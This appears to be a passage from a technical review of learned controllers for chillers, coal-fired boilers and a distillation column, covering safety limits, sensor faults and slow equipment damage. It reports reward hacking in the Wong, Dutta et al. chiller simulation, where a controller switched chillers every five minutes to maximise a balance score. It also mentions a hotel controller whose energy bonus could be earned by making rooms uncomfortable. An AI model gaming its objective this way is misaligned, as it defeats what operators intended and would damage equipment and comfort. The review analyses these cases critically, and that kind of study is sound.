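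Trane and the managers drew up the list before the tests. A manager could look at a particular situation and say whether it was acceptable, but none had ever needed to list every unacceptable situation in advance, let alone in mathematical form. One of the resulting limits on a temperature was:

limit = min(*h*₃, 3 + max(*h*₁, min(*l*₁, *l*₁ + (*h*₁ − *l*₁) ÷ (*h*₂ − *l*₂) × (*o*₁ − *l*₂))))

Luo and colleagues say only that the symbols are a mixture of measurements and values chosen by the manager. But the formula resembles a common rule that allows warmer chilled water on cooler days. In an example from ASHRAE (2017), the American society of heating and cooling engineers, the water setpoint is 42°F when the outdoor temperature is above 59°F, and it rises steadily to 52°F as the outdoor temperature falls to 50°F. With those numbers, an outdoor temperature of 54.5°F gives 47°F, and the 3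 added in the formula allows the water to reach 50°F, unless the manager has set a lower ceiling, *h*₃.

Limits that make sense individually can conflict. In an invented example, one limit might require two chillers to run on warm afternoons, another might require at least 1,000 gallons a minute through each running chiller, and a third might cap the total at 1,800 gallons a minute. No setting would satisfy all three on a warm afternoon. Similar conflicts during the tests sometimes led BCOOLER to discard every combination. The engineers traced the conflicts and worked with Trane to resolve them.

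Luo and colleagues found other overly strict limits by comparing BCOOLER's decisions with those of the conventional rules. Several times, the rules had taken an action that BCOOLER would have chosen if its limits had allowed it. Some limits on readings were so tight that both BCOOLER and the conventional rules broke them. They relaxed these limits too.

Both kinds of discovery expose limits that are too strict. A missing limit would not cause an empty list or a complaint that BCOOLER had too little freedom. The comparison with the rules could help find missing limits if engineers also looked for actions that only BCOOLER took and asked what those actions might damage.

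ASHRAE Standard 231, which defines a language for building-control rules that both people and machines can read, could make such comparisons easier. If a plant's existing rules were written in that language, engineers could check them against a proposed list of limits and find many of the conflicts before a learned controller took over. They would still have to think of any harm that the plant had avoided only because of how the old rules usually ran it.

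### Returning to the old rules

BCOOLER had the same kinds of safeguards as Google's data-centre system, including a second check by the local controls and a manual off switch. Control returned automatically to the conventional rules if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, or if it produced no action because of a software fault or conflicting limits.

An operator had to flip a switch on the building's side to turn the controller back on, so it could not resume by itself after a failure. Some of these interruptions led the engineers to faulty data that automatic checks had missed. In their data checks, they found sensors that were stuck on one value, sensors whose readings jumped suddenly, and sensors whose units differed from those in the limits.

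### Protecting the chillers

Frequent starts and stops wear out a chiller, but the energy objective did not include this wear. The managers therefore did not allow a chiller to switch on and off more than once every two hours.

The limit was difficult for BCOOLER to handle because its networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. Before switching off a chiller, a controller has to predict whether the others can meet demand for the next two hours. Luo and colleagues therefore used separate rules, based on engineering knowledge and past data, to decide how many chillers to run. They also left the order in which the chillers ran to the existing controls, since balancing wear between machines takes weeks.

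An objective meant to account for wear can make it worse. *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Dutta et al., 2022) tested this in a simulator with two chillers, only one of which was supposed to run at a time. The goal was for each chiller to run for a few hours before the other took over. The reward included a balance score, which was 0 if one chiller did all the running and 1 if both ran for equal time.

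One learned controller switched chillers every five minutes. After ten minutes, each chiller had run for five, which gave the highest possible balance score. Another controller sensibly ran the first chiller for four hours and scored zero for balance the whole time. The rapid switching earned a higher total reward, even though it would damage real chillers. This is reward hacking, because the balance score was meant to reduce wear.

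Wong and colleagues tried penalizing frequent switching, but the controllers then struggled to learn anything useful. Splitting the job between two learned controllers worked better. One chose which chiller to run and for how long, up to four hours, while the other adjusted the water temperature during that time. This pair used 10% less energy than the controller that switched rapidly, partly because starting a chiller takes extra energy.

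*A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), a case study from an Australian university, ranks the requirements instead. The controller receives a large negative reward until it has met each hard constraint in an order chosen by experts, and energy comes last. Frequent switching is still only a weighted penalty, so the designers have to choose how heavily to penalize each start.

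### A limit tied to one sensor

BCOOLER once set a chiller to 47°F although the limit on the supply water was 45°F. The limit applied to a shared sensor in the main supply pipe, but the chiller held its setpoint using its own sensor, which read 2°F higher. The 47°F setting therefore met the limit by bringing the shared reading to exactly 45°F. Setting the chiller to 45°F would have brought that reading to 43°F, cooling the water more than the limit required.

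Luo and colleagues present this as BCOOLER successfully correcting for a badly calibrated sensor. The correction is right if the chiller's sensor was faulty. However, a steady gap between two sensors' readings does not show which sensor is wrong, and BCOOLER had no independent measurement of the water. It treated the shared sensor as correct because the limit was defined by that sensor's readings.

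| Chiller setpoint | Shared sensor reads | True temperature if the chiller's sensor is wrong | True temperature if the shared sensor is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45°F | 43°F | 43°F | 45°F |
| 47°F | 45°F | 45°F | 47°F |

If the shared sensor had been reading 2°F too low, the ordinary setpoint of 45°F would have been exactly right, and BCOOLER's setting would have put the water 2°F over the limit while the sensor showed it in compliance. The automatic return to the old rules would not have helped, because it relied on the same reading. The uncertainty margin would not have helped either, because all ten networks were trained on that sensor's readings and their predictions would have matched. The energy meter would have recorded a saving, and the comparison between days would have attributed it to BCOOLER.

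The harm here would probably have been small. In *Performance of Energy Consumption and Indoor Air Quality*, Jiao, He and colleagues simulated a faulty chilled-water sensor in a four-floor building in Wuhan. When the sensor read too low, the water became warmer, energy use fell and comfort changed only slightly. When it read too high, energy use rose and comfort became noticeably worse. They simulated readings up to 4°C too low, while the gap in BCOOLER's case was about 1.1°C.

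According to ASHRAE, slightly warmer water often has little effect because indoor humidity depends mainly on the temperature of the air leaving the cooling coils, and the coils can usually hold that temperature by letting more water through. Once a valve is fully open, no more water can get through, and the air becomes warmer and damper. A 2°F error would therefore matter most on hot, humid days at full demand. The same error could matter much more in a plant where the limit protected a chemical reaction or stored medicine.

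Sensor errors of this kind are common. *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (2021) cites a figure that biased or drifting sensors cause more than 25% of faults in one type of air-supply unit. Luo and colleagues saw readings drift at their own sites, and jump when technicians recalibrated the chillers' sensors. A jump could cause trouble even if BCOOLER's correction had been right. If a technician fixed the chiller's sensor overnight, a setpoint of 47°F would produce water at 47°F the next morning, though the shared sensor would at least show the violation.

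A simple check can catch the original gap. CopperTree Analytics' *Chilled Water System* describes a fault-detection rule, based on an ASHRAE guideline, that compares a running chiller's sensor with the shared one and alerts staff if they differ by too much for too long. The alert doesn't identify which sensor is wrong, so somebody has to check both against a third thermometer. Until then, the operator could apply the limit to the higher of the two readings. BCOOLER would have had to stay at 45°F, which is safe whichever sensor is wrong but would use more energy than necessary if the chiller's sensor is faulty.

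### Newer ways of stating limits

There is still no standard way to express comfort limits. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review, cites one trial that reported an effect on comfort of less than 0.5°C, another that kept rooms within 1.2°C of their setpoints, and a third that kept the predicted share of dissatisfied occupants below 10%. A manager could not easily use one of these results to choose a limit for another building.

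Many learned controllers are trained with a penalty for discomfort instead of strict limits. Luo and colleagues rejected this approach because they found it very hard to get managers to say how large the penalties should be. Other researchers often choose the weights by trial. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, cite a review of 79 studies that found 68 reward formulas with weights chosen this way. In their own simulation of a heated house in Brussels, switching between a weighted penalty and a near-strict limit changed energy use by 7% to 33%. Three algorithms given the same large weight differed by at most 2%.

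Even a carefully tuned penalty may not suit another building. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) explains this with the limit's shadow price, the extra cost of tightening the limit slightly. The optimizer saves money by breaking the limit if the penalty is lower than the shadow price, and behaves as though the limit were strict if the penalty is higher.

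Chen and colleagues chose the penalty that worked best in 30 simulated training cases. Its combined score for comfort, energy and carbon was slightly better there than that of a strict limit. On 48 new buildings, the same penalty scored 3.9% worse than the strict limit, and in Phoenix 11.6% worse. A lower penalty had worsened the score by only 7.5% in the training cases, but on the new buildings it made the score almost five times as bad, because the controller gave up comfort nearly everywhere. The strict limit needed no tuning, and it is the better choice as long as comfort is worth more than it costs to maintain, which someone still has to judge.

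A violation budget may be easier for a manager to state. Shi, Salzmann and Jones (2024), in *Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control*, let the temperature leave its comfort range for a chosen share of the time, such as 5%. The controller keeps a running balance, which it updates at every 15-minute step:

new balance = old balance + 0.5 × (0.05 − violation)

Here "violation" is 1 if the temperature is out of range and 0 otherwise. Each step out of range lowers the balance by 0.475 and each step in range raises it by 0.025, so it takes 19 steps in range, or nearly five hours, to make up for one violation. As the balance falls, the controller keeps a larger safety margin. When the balance reaches zero, the building's conventional controller takes over.

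In a simulated house, a version without the budget let the temperature go out of range 19.9% of the time and used 68.0% of the conventional controller's energy. With a 5% budget, the temperature was out of range 4.5% of the time and energy use was 69.9%. Shi and colleagues also tested the method in an occupied lecture hall, where it met its budget and used 20.5% less energy than the usual controls. The budget limits how often the temperature is out of range, but not by how far. That is acceptable for a slightly cool office but unsuitable where a single large excursion could break something.

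BCOOLER's uncertainty margin measured disagreement between networks, which can be small even when they are all wrong. *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control* (Xu, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates the margin from the errors in past predictions, a method called conformal prediction. Suppose that in 90% of past cases the water was no more than 0.8°F warmer than predicted. To keep the water at or below 45°F with about 90% reliability, the controller then accepts only predictions of 44.2°F or below. This works as long as future errors resemble past ones.

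In a stress test on a simulated house, these margins removed all temperature violations by two learned controllers and 99.4% of those by an MPC controller. But errors accumulate as the controller predicts further ahead, so the margins have to grow. With a long horizon and a strict guarantee, they can cover the whole permitted range, leaving the controller with no acceptable temperature. A better margin also doesn't fix the sensor problem, because the past errors are measured against the same sensor's readings.

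Some designers add a few fixed limits that no learned component can change. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a trial in an occupied house where a separate program blocked every thermostat setpoint below 17°C. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, built a hotel cooling controller that can move a valve by at most 10 percentage points at each five-minute step. They also dropped a bonus for using less energy than a target, because the controller could have earned it by closing the valve and letting the building become uncomfortable.

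Their system also screens sensor readings before it learns from them. It restricts temperatures to a physically plausible range and caps how far one reading can change the model. These checks protect it against a sensor that suddenly reports 200°C, but they would miss one that is always 2°F off. The valve controller has so far run on 104 units only in shadow mode, where it logs its recommendations without carrying them out. Nobody yet knows how it affects comfort or energy use in a working hotel.

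## Coal-fired boilers tuned by neural networks

Power companies began tuning coal-fired boilers with neural networks in the 1990s. These boilers burn coal in a tall furnace lined with water-filled tubes, and the steam drives a turbine. Conventional controls set the total amounts of coal and air to match the power demanded. Dozens of dampers and feeders then divide them among the burners, and operators have considerable freedom in choosing the damper and feeder settings. The neural-network optimizer adjusts those settings, usually to burn less coal or to cut nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog and acid rain.

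### Less air and cooler flames

NOx forms when nitrogen from the coal or the air combines with oxygen in the flame. A cooler flame with less oxygen produces less NOx. In a method called air staging, operators give the burners less air than the coal needs and add the rest higher up the furnace, as "overfire air", to finish the burning. In the oxygen-poor zone, some of the NOx already formed turns back into harmless nitrogen.

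The drawback is that carbon burns in two steps:

carbon + oxygen → carbon monoxide

carbon monoxide + oxygen → carbon dioxide

If the oxygen is too scarce or arrives too late, poisonous carbon monoxide goes up the chimney and unburned carbon ends up in the ash. The carbon is wasted fuel, and too much of it makes the ash impossible to recycle. Turner and Mayes (2004) note in *Advanced Optimisation of Coal-Fired Power Plant Operations* that low-NOx burners generally increase unburned carbon. Surplus air also wastes heat by carrying it up the chimney.

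Oxygen-poor gas also corrodes the furnace walls. *Using a genetic algorithm and CFD to identify low NOx configurations* (Dal Secco, Juan and colleagues, 2015) reports that wall tubes normally lose less than 0.25 mm of metal a year, but can lose up to 1 mm where low-NOx firing leaves the gas short of oxygen. Sulphur and chlorine in the coal make the corrosion worse. Ash can also melt at a lower temperature in such gas, which helps it stick to the walls as slag.

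Dal Secco and colleagues, who work for the French power company EDF, tested how an optimizer would handle these conflicts in a simulated 600-megawatt boiler. Their program started with 52 boiler settings, then repeatedly combined and altered the best ones for 50 generations. Its objective put a price on NOx, carbon monoxide, unburned carbon, uneven heating and corrosion. Five of the settings it found show how the costs rise:

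| NOx reduction | Corrosion cost (euros a year) | Unburned carbon in ash |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 4,800 | 0.4% |
| 40% | 4,800 | 0.4% |
| 51% | 16,700 | 0.7% |
| 53% | 39,600 | 0.8% |
| 54% | 60,800 | 0.8% |

The last three points of NOx reduction more than triple the cost of corrosion. Dal Secco and colleagues preferred the 40% setting to the 54% one, which an optimizer that counted only NOx would have chosen. The exact costs depend on the simulation and the coal, and the carbon figures are only a rough guide because nobody had measured how readily this coal burns.

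In the simulation, the settings that produced the least NOx also burned most of the coal low in the furnace, which concentrated heat on the bottom walls. Tubes there can overheat until they leak. Operators of these boilers usually tilt the burners upwards to prevent this, but that raises NOx.

### NeuSIGHT and GNOCIS

The early developers knew about most of these conflicts. EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, focused its first optimization work on combustion because of the trade-offs among NOx, unburned carbon and efficiency. *Combustion optimization using an expert system and neural networks*, a paper from Lehigh University and the Potomac Electric Power Company, describes a program that first guided an engineer safely through a series of boiler tests. A neural network then learned from the results how the boiler's settings affected NOx, efficiency, unburned carbon and the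 darkness of the smoke.

Pegasus Technologies sold a system called NeuSIGHT that retrained itself as the coal and the equipment changed. Its 1998 paper, *Neural network-based combustion optimization reduces NOx emissions while improving performance*, covers boilers of 146 to 800 megawatts. NeuSIGHT ran in advisory mode on most of them and in closed loop on several. The company reported that NOx fell by up to 60%, efficiency improved by up to 2% and unburned carbon fell by up to 30%. These are the vendor's best results and may come from different boilers. NS Energy later reported that more than 25 sites had installed NeuSIGHT and that most ran it in closed loop.

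GNOCIS, the Generic NOx Control Intelligent System, came from a group of British and American power companies, research bodies and government departments. *GNOCIS an update of the generic NOx control intelligent system* explains that engineers could set it to minimize NOx within limits on carbon monoxide and efficiency, or to minimize unburned carbon within a limit on NOx. At Kingsnorth, a British power station, engineers chose the second option, aiming to keep NOx below 390 parts per million.

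The best-known American trial was on a 500-megawatt boiler at Georgia Power's Plant Hammond. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Demonstration of advanced combustion NOx control techniques for a wall-fired boiler* reports that new burners and overfire air together cut NOx by 68%. The GNOCIS software could cut NOx by a further 10% to 15% while also improving efficiency. If that further cut applies to the remaining NOx, the software would remove another 3% to 5% of the original amount. The department's summary gives no figures for carbon monoxide, unburned carbon or corrosion with GNOCIS running.

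### The Baldwin demonstration

The US Energy Department later paid 45% of the cost of a $19 million trial at the Baldwin power station in Illinois. The software company NeuCo paid the rest and wrote the final report, so the results come from the vendor. *Demonstration of Integrated Optimization Software at the Baldwin Energy Complex* (James, McDermott and colleagues, 2008) describes closed-loop optimizers on three boilers of nearly 600 megawatts each. The combustion optimizer typically adjusts 25 to 50 settings on a boiler, in small steps every few minutes. To limit the risk, the plant let the optimizer use only some of the available settings. Operators could switch off the whole program or any individual adjustment.

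Two of the boilers burn coal in barrel-shaped chambers called cyclones, where molten slag has to keep flowing out. Their design suited high-sulphur Illinois coal, but the plant now burned low-sulphur coal from the Powder River Basin, whose slag flows well over a much narrower range of temperatures. If the slag hardens, it can fill a cyclone so completely that workers have to shut down the boiler and break it up with dynamite.

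Reducing the air lowered NOx but raised the risk of blockage, and the cyclones had no reliable thermometers or oxygen sensors. An experienced engineer used to judge each flame's colour through a sight glass twice a day. NeuCo used a signal from the flame scanners in place of temperature readings and set the optimizer to keep that signal above 65%. The software also alerted staff when the signal fell below that level. After difficulties in 2005, NeuCo added rules that changed the optimizer's priorities when slag flow began to deteriorate.

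The scanner signal was an improvised safeguard, since plants normally use it only to detect a flame for the safety interlock. A faulty scanner could therefore give both the optimizer and the interlock false readings. James and colleagues report no such failure, and they say average flame quality improved on both boilers, although the air supply on the first fell from about 91% to 87% of what complete combustion needs.

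Limits on carbon monoxide and ash are much less clear. *CCPI bears first fruit*, a mid-project article in Power Magazine, lists wall corrosion, blocked cyclones and extra unburned carbon among the problems the optimizer had to avoid. But James and colleagues list the goals for the cyclone boilers as flame quality, efficiency and the use of ammonia, which a catalyst needs to remove NOx from the exhaust. Their summary of results has no figures for carbon monoxide, unburned carbon or corrosion.

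To measure the benefits, they compared a year without the optimizers to a later year when the optimizers were running. They also trained one neural network on each period and gave both networks the same weather, power output and condenser pressure, so that differences in these would not distort the comparison. The results at high output are below. Heat rate is the fuel energy needed for each unit of electricity, so lower is better.

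| Change with optimizers | Boiler 1 | Boiler 2 | Boiler 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimney NOx, measured | −1.2% | −6.0% | −4.7% |
| Chimney NOx, corrected | −12.2% | −2.7% | −3.8% |
| Ammonia use, measured | −27.4% | −8.6% | No catalyst |
| Ammonia use, corrected | −21.8% | −2.1% | No catalyst |
| Heat rate, measured | −0.5% | −0.8% | +0.3% |
| Heat rate, corrected | −0.8% | −0.9% | −0.3% |

NeuCo's headline figure was a 12% to 14% cut in the NOx leaving the furnace, which it calculated by adding the average percentage falls in chimney NOx and ammonia use. Adding them overstates the cut. Furnace NOx either reaches the chimney or reacts with ammonia in the catalyst, so its percentage fall should lie between the other two. Using the corrected figures in the table, the average cut for the three boilers is between 6% and 9%, still above the project's 5% target.

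Heat rate improved by only 0.3% before correction and about 0.7% after it, which was less than half the 1.5% target. James and colleagues attribute the shortfall largely to the plant's priorities. Baldwin had to keep its 30-day average NOx below a legal cap and its cyclones clear, so it ranked both above efficiency. Coal quality also declined during the project, which may have hidden some of the gain.

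A separate optimizer decided when to use jets of steam or water to clean soot from the third boiler. Cleaning a tube that is already clean can erode or crack it, and tube failures are the most common cause of unplanned shutdowns. The boiler used 15% less cleaning steam with the optimizers on. This probably reduced wear, but NeuCo could not link it directly to fewer leaks.

Too little cleaning also causes trouble. A faulty temperature sensor once stopped the boiler's existing cleaning system, and operators missed the alarm. The new optimizer detected that part of the boiler had hardly been cleaned for eight hours, while ash was starting to block the gas flow. Staff cleaned the area manually, and engineers then added the pressure difference across it to the optimizer's objectives.

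### DeepThermal

The Baldwin software adjusted the boilers while learning from them. A Chinese system called DeepThermal learned entirely from old records, as did the data-centre controller that its lead developer, Xianyuan Zhan, worked on later. The developers' paper, *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021), reports that four large coal-fired plants had installed the system.

For each plant they used one to two years of records from more than 700 sensors, sampled every 20 to 30 seconds. They first trained a neural network to simulate the boiler. It has three linked parts, for grinding the coal, burning it and making steam. A second program then learned a policy from both the records and the simulator, with this reward:

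reward = 0.8 × combustion efficiency + 0.2 × NOx reduction

One unit of efficiency therefore counts as much as four units of NOx reduction, on the scales the developers chose. They gave efficiency more weight because it is the main concern of many power plants.

Breaches of the safety limits on power output, furnace pressure and temperatures were combined into one score, using weights chosen by experts. The program had to keep the expected score below a threshold. During training, the penalty rose automatically when the score was too high and fell when it was low, so nobody had to guess the right penalty in advance. But because only the expected total counts, good results on some limits can offset a breach of another.

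Zhan and colleagues took two steps to keep the program from trusting the simulator about settings that operators had rarely or never used:

1. They made small random changes to the inputs of each simulated step. If the simulator's predictions then varied too much, they discarded the step.
2. They estimated how closely each remaining step resembled the plant's records. Familiar steps kept their full reward, while unfamiliar ones received less.

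The second step divides the reward by 1 + κ × *d*, where *d* is how far the step falls below a threshold of familiarity and κ sets the strength of the penalty. With κ at 5, the value used in separate benchmark tests, a shortfall of 0.2 halves the reward. The penalty has the same purpose as BCOOLER's uncertainty margins, but it applies during training rather than when the controller chooses an action.

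DeepThermal runs in advisory mode. A screen shows each current setting with the recommended value beneath it, in red if the two differ a lot and yellow if they differ moderately. Operators make the changes themselves, so they can reject advice that looks dangerous. They are less likely to spot advice that does slow damage, because the boiler's instruments would look normal.

The developers tested the advice at the Nanning power station at outputs of 270, 290 and 310 megawatts. Combustion efficiency rose by at most 0.52, 0.31 and 0.48 percentage points respectively in about an hour, while NOx stayed roughly level. In three tests at Langfang, efficiency rose by 0.51 to 0.65 points, and NOx fell by about 8% in one of them. Most of the tests lasted 1 to 1.5 hours.

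Zhan and colleagues estimate that a gain of half a point would save a 600-megawatt boiler more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. But each reported gain is the highest increase over the starting value, with no second boiler for comparison, so the average gain over a year could well be lower.

The heavy weight on efficiency showed no sign of increasing NOx. Unburned carbon and exhaust temperature also fell at Nanning, which suggests that the coal burned better. Zhan and colleagues count a drop in exhaust oxygen as further evidence of improvement, since less surplus air carries away less heat. But having less surplus air also leaves a smaller margin against oxygen-poor gas near the walls, and they report no measurements of that gas or of carbon monoxide.

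### Damage slower than the test

Corrosion is far too slow to show up in tests like these. In an hour and a half, a tube corroding at 1 mm a year loses 0.00017 mm (1.5 ÷ 8,760), and a tube corroding at the normal rate of 0.25 mm a year loses 0.00004 mm. The difference is about a five-hundredth of the width of a human hair.

If inspectors can reliably detect a loss of 0.1 mm, they would need about seven weeks of boiler operation to tell the two rates apart, because the faster rate removes an extra 0.75 mm a year. They would also need access to the tubes, which usually means waiting for a shutdown. Baldwin's third boiler once ran for more than 370 days without one. If a tube can safely lose 2 mm of metal, the faster rate shortens its life from eight years to two, but an efficiency test would measure only the coal saved.

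Slag builds up faster, but an hour may still be too short. The blockage at Baldwin developed over about eight hours.

Longer records do not help an optimizer avoid damage that the sensors do not measure. DeepThermal's one to two years of data covered enough time for serious corrosion, but ordinary boiler sensors do not measure tube thickness, so the program could not learn which settings had thinned the tubes. Its developers planned to retrain it every few months as equipment deteriorated. Retraining lets the program adapt to a worn boiler but does not make it penalize settings that cause wear.

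The cause of damage that takes years to appear is also hard to identify. James and colleagues noticed that shutdowns of Baldwin's third boiler became more frequent during the project, and suggested that wear after a long period of reliable running might partly explain this. Their data cannot show whether the optimizers contributed, because the coal and the age of the equipment also changed. These trials documented no case of an optimizer corroding a boiler, but none published the measurements that would reveal one.

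A faster check is to measure the conditions that cause corrosion. When EDF tried low-NOx settings on real boilers in 2011 and 2012, its engineers put probes near the walls to measure carbon monoxide and oxygen. Dal Secco and colleagues also estimated metal loss from the carbon monoxide level, tube temperature and hours of exposure, using a formula based on tests in an experimental furnace. An operator could use the formula to set a limit on carbon monoxide at the wall, and a controller could respond within minutes. The limit would protect only the places with probes, so inspectors would still have to check the tubes at each shutdown.

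### Longer runs and later systems

Later systems have pursued more goals and run for longer. Power Magazine describes closed-loop neural networks that minimize carbon monoxide as well as NOx, in response to a US rule on toxic air pollution. Carbon monoxide, one of the earlier side effects, is therefore now part of the objective, though its level in the chimney is a poor guide to the gas beside a particular wall. At Longview Power in the United States, the equipment maker Babcock & Wilcox first installed a system to control slag, then added an optimizer to cut emissions and fuel use.

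Tuttle, Vesel and colleagues followed one optimizer for two years in *Long-Term Hybrid AI-Expert Combustion Optimization System*. The University of Utah and the software vendor Griffin Open Systems ran the study. Neural networks predicted the effects of more than 80 settings, and separate expert rules handled adverse conditions. NOx fell by more than 22.5%, and the system was in service more than 86% of the time.

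Tuttle and colleagues also set out to study effects on the rest of the plant, and they report better temperature control. Two years is long enough to measure corrosion, since fast corrosion would remove 1.5 mm more than normal corrosion in that time, but their summary includes no figures for tube thickness.

A project presented to the US Energy Department's National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL) aimed to make such measurements continuous. Its engineers set out to build small sensors that track metal loss, tube temperature, heat and ash deposits in a working boiler. They also planned control rules that would use the readings to reduce tube loss during low-NOx operation.

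## A distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant

ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber at Yokkaichi in Japan. Since 2022, a reinforcement-learning controller from the automation company Yokogawa has run a distillation column there in closed loop, moving two valves that operators used to adjust by hand. The companies report a large saving in steam and no side effects. Unlike most of the boiler tests, this run of more than four years is long enough for slow damage to appear.

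### The column and its two valves

The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber. Vapour rises from heated liquid at the bottom and condenses on trays above, and the substance that boils at a lower temperature collects towards the top. The substances in this column boil at nearly the same temperature, so small changes in heating can spoil the separation.

Part of the column's heat comes from steam, which takes fuel to produce. The rest is waste heat from other processes, which costs little but varies. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, an article by a Yokogawa vice president, reports that rain and daily temperature swings also disturb the column.

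Operators had to keep the liquid level steady, use as much waste heat as possible and keep the butadiene pure. These aims conflict. Using more waste heat saves steam but makes the heating less steady, so the liquid boils away at a varying rate and its level shifts. Swings in the level can reduce the product's quality, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*.

The plant had tried PID controllers and advanced process control, which uses a model of the process to adjust the PID setpoints, but neither could manage these valves. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that operators adjusted the two valves about every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, described this routine at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference. The company chose the column because it needed so much manual work, and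 kept conventional control wherever that worked well.

The learned controller sets the valve positions directly instead of giving setpoints to PID controllers, so a poor decision moves the valves unless a limit blocks it.

### How the algorithm learns

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018. They do not appear to have published the reward they used at Yokkaichi, but earlier papers explain the main ideas.

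The method began with robots. Cui (2017), in *Practical Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Systems with High Dimensional States*, trained a robotic hand to unscrew a bottle cap, choosing among 625 actions. A real hand can make only a limited number of attempts, and a program with little data may change its policy too sharply and stop improving. Cui therefore penalized large changes. In simplified form:

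score of a new policy = expected reward − (1/η) × divergence from the old policy

A larger η allows bigger changes. The divergence is the sum, over all actions, of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the action's probability under the new policy and *q* its probability under the old one. Suppose the old policy opens a valve half the time and closes it the other half. Raising the chance of opening to 60% gives a divergence of 0.02, and raising it to 90% gives 0.37, about 18 times as much. The policy therefore tends to change in small steps, and each round of trials stays close to situations the program has already encountered.

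"Kernel" means the algorithm estimates an action's value from similar situations in the data. "Factorial" means it splits up the set of actions. Ten valves with five possible moves each have almost 10 million combinations, but only 50 individual moves. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) tested a closely related algorithm on a simulated chemical plant, where it performed about as well as a leading model-based controller.

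The clearest published test on real equipment used water. Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, ran FKDPP's parent algorithm on three connected tanks. Every two seconds it changed a valve's opening by −3, −1, 0, 1 or 3 percentage points, aiming to hold the lowest tank at 30% full. The reward was:

reward = 0.1 × (30 − |level − 30|)

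The program trained for 30 trials, which took about four hours.

| Controller | Time to settle (seconds) | Average level afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 208 | 29.96 |
| Learned, one set of readings per step | Did not settle reliably | 26.56 ± 11.95 |
| Learned, four sets of readings per step | 82 | 31.36 ± 1.49 |

The better of the learned controllers opened the valve fully, then began closing it before the water reached its target level, so the level hardly overshot, though it settled a little high. Takami and colleagues had tuned the PID controller with a 1942 method that often causes overshoot, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. The reward depended only on the level, so it did not penalize any extra wear on the valve.

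### From simulator to closed loop

The project began in August 2020, about 17 months before the controller's first long run. It went through four stages:

1. **Simulator.** Yokogawa modelled the column on a plant simulator, and FKDPP learned to control the model in about 30 trials.
2. **Engineers' review.** Engineers checked the program's decisions against past records and live readings. Yokogawa (2022) lists their questions, which included how it handled past problems and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If they could not explain its behaviour, or the energy saving was unclear, they went back to training.
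3. **Advisory mode.** For six months, operators typed in the recommendations they accepted, as power-station staff did with DeepThermal.
4. **Closed loop.** The program moved the valves within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the program off.

The months in advisory mode tested the program on the real column, over more than one season, while a person could still refuse an action. Neither the simulator nor the past records could provide that test. Even then, Sakura said, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier."

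The AI learned in 30 trials, but the project as a whole was not fast. Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025), in *Smart control, real impact*, describe the seven to eight months that advanced process control typically takes to install as a drawback. In Chemical Processing's podcast interview *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), Yokogawa's Karthik Gopalakrishnan gives a longer timeline for FKDPP, one to two years, because it needs testing and validation.

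### The 35-day run and the steam saving

The controller's first continuous run lasted 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and ended when the plant shut down for scheduled maintenance. ENEOS Materials had set 30 days as the test of success. Nobody took over the valves during the run, and all the butadiene met its specification.

A member of the production team recalls operators phoning several times to ask whether they could stop the program, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The lack of manual takeovers therefore depended partly on people deciding to leave the program running.

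The controller restarted after the maintenance, and over the next year it coped with outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C. Yokogawa (2023) reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control. A footnote gives the baseline as the steam "previously used to maintain the liquid level", but Donepudi and colleagues apply the 40% to the column's total steam consumption. If a column used 10 tonnes of steam an hour, including 4 to maintain the level, a 40% cut in those 4 tonnes would save 1.6 tonnes, or 16% of the total. The companies do not appear to have published the actual tonnage.

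They also compared the controller with earlier manual operation, which is weaker evidence than BCOOLER's comparison of alternating days. Results under manual control depended on who was on shift, so the measured saving could depend on which period was used as the baseline.

In 2026 Sakura said that the controller had run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, without model-related problems. It did not use the same model throughout. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that one model had stayed in use even after changes to the plant during a shutdown, but later reported that a new, more stable version started in April 2022. Both statements can be true only if they refer to different shutdowns or use "model" in different senses. The four years of service therefore show that the companies can keep such a controller working, but are weaker evidence of how long one version can go without an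 update.

### How much four trouble-free years prove

The length of a clean record limits which problems it can rule out. If problems occur at random at an average rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in a period *T* is e^(−*rT*), which drops below 5% when *rT* exceeds 3. A clean run of 35 days is therefore good evidence only against problems that occur more often than about once every 12 days, and four clean years only against those that occur more often than about once every 16 months.

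The calculation also assumes that somebody would notice a problem and attribute it to the model. Staff might instead record a worn valve as ordinary maintenance, or treat an unsteady flow into the next unit as a fault in that unit.

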